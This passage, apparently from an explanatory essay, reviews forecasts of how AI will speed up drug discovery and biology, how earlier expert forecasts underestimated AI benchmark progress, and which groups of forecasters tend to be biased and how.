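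For medicine, the panel estimated what share of the sales of recently approved US drugs will come from AI-discovered drugs in 2027, 2030 and 2040. Trials and approval take about a decade, so the 2027 and 2030 estimates depend almost entirely on drugs companies found years ago. Only the 2040 estimate could reflect whether today's AI is finding better drugs. Forecasters would also have to agree on what counts as an AI-discovered drug, which is already disputed.

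Other forecasting questions resolve sooner but are less informative. In February 2026 the drug company Roche asked forecasters on Good Judgment Open (2026) about the first regulatory filings for new drugs by four companies that use AI, including Insilico Medicine and Recursion. Such filings show that a company is ready to test a drug in people, but they don't show how long the search took or whether the drug works.

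Long-range medical forecasts tend to focus on the steps after discovery. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes the reasoning behind one forecast on a plan to prevent most common colds by 2040. Under the plan, products would reach the market in five to seven years or more, which leaves little time for large trials, approval and mass use. Many people might not bother with a regular nasal spray for a mild illness. The United States also doesn't routinely count colds, so a 50% reduction might be impossible to prove even if it happened.

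A question's wording can change what the answers mean. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, one question asked panelists to predict how the panel would later judge AI progress. The institute first reported the answers as direct forecasts of that progress, then corrected its report after readers objected.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the *International AI Safety Report* to advise governments, with help from more than 100 experts. They consider it plausible that AI progress will slow, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically by 2030, a range too wide to give much guidance on how fast biology will move.

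### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests. In late 2025 the median expert on the panel predicted that the best system would solve 14% of the hard problems in the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so the model had solved five. In an earlier study, the institute found that experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

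Aigazine reports that 23% of the experts expected AI to solve FrontierMath, a collection of very hard math problems, by 2030. In September 2026, QbitAI reported that Epoch AI had declared the hardest tier saturated.

The longest record comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 people made forecasts about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that subject experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall. But on AI, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the advances that later happened, compared with 24.6% from subject experts.

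Those two averages overstate the error because they include only the advances that happened. Someone who gives 10% to each of ten possible advances should expect one of them to occur. Judging only that forecast would make a good forecaster look far too cautious. But the misses on test scores were all underestimates, so forecasters do seem to have been too cautious about AI's abilities.

Forecasts of how AI's abilities will affect people's work have a shorter record than forecasts of the abilities themselves, and the errors have been different. The developers in METR's trial expected AI to save them time, but it slowed them down. In medicine, officials were too optimistic about the human genome and too cautious about the COVID-19 vaccine. A forecaster who expects rapid progress because of AI's test results should not simply raise the estimate for biology by the same amount.

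Biologists also sometimes assume that test scores carry over to the laboratory. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched teams of specialists on a test of virology problems. In the later trial with novices in a real laboratory, good test scores translated into only modest practical help. AI could still raise the risk by helping trained specialists.

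### Who is likely to be wrong, and how

Laboratory scientists tend to judge AI by the experiments they already do. A researcher who took blood from 200 people is right that AI can't draw blood faster, but a better design might have needed only 100. Hebenstreit and colleagues reinforced this habit by asking about finished projects, whose design was already fixed. Scientists may also underestimate how much of their waiting comes from queues and paperwork.

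AI researchers work in a field where a computer can quickly check most ideas, and they may expect the same in other fields. Forethought says its interviewers found the five researchers through their own contacts, and that the researchers' views best represent people who expect fairly rapid progress. Even so, the researchers gave cautious answers about experiments, perhaps because they routinely wait for computing power.

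Companies have a financial interest in large numbers. Four of the 20 published speed-ups come from a consultancy, a seller of coding software and the automated laboratory, and Amodei's estimate for biology comes from the head of an AI company. But company staff know about unreleased systems, so their forecasts deserve attention. The gap between Anthropic staff's estimate of 12 and METR's figure of about 2 suggests how far an outside check can lower such numbers. The two aren't directly comparable, though, because the first describes people and the second describes a company's progress.

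Forecasters can reduce these biases by asking each group only about what it knows. Laboratory scientists can say how long each step takes and which waits no method can avoid, and AI researchers can estimate how fast their systems will improve at work on a computer. Neither group has good data on how many experiments better choices would make unnecessary. Researchers could collect some by having independent experts review finished projects and mark the experiments that a careful planner would have skipped, given what people knew at the time. The 12 months spent optimising the wrong thing would be a good first case.
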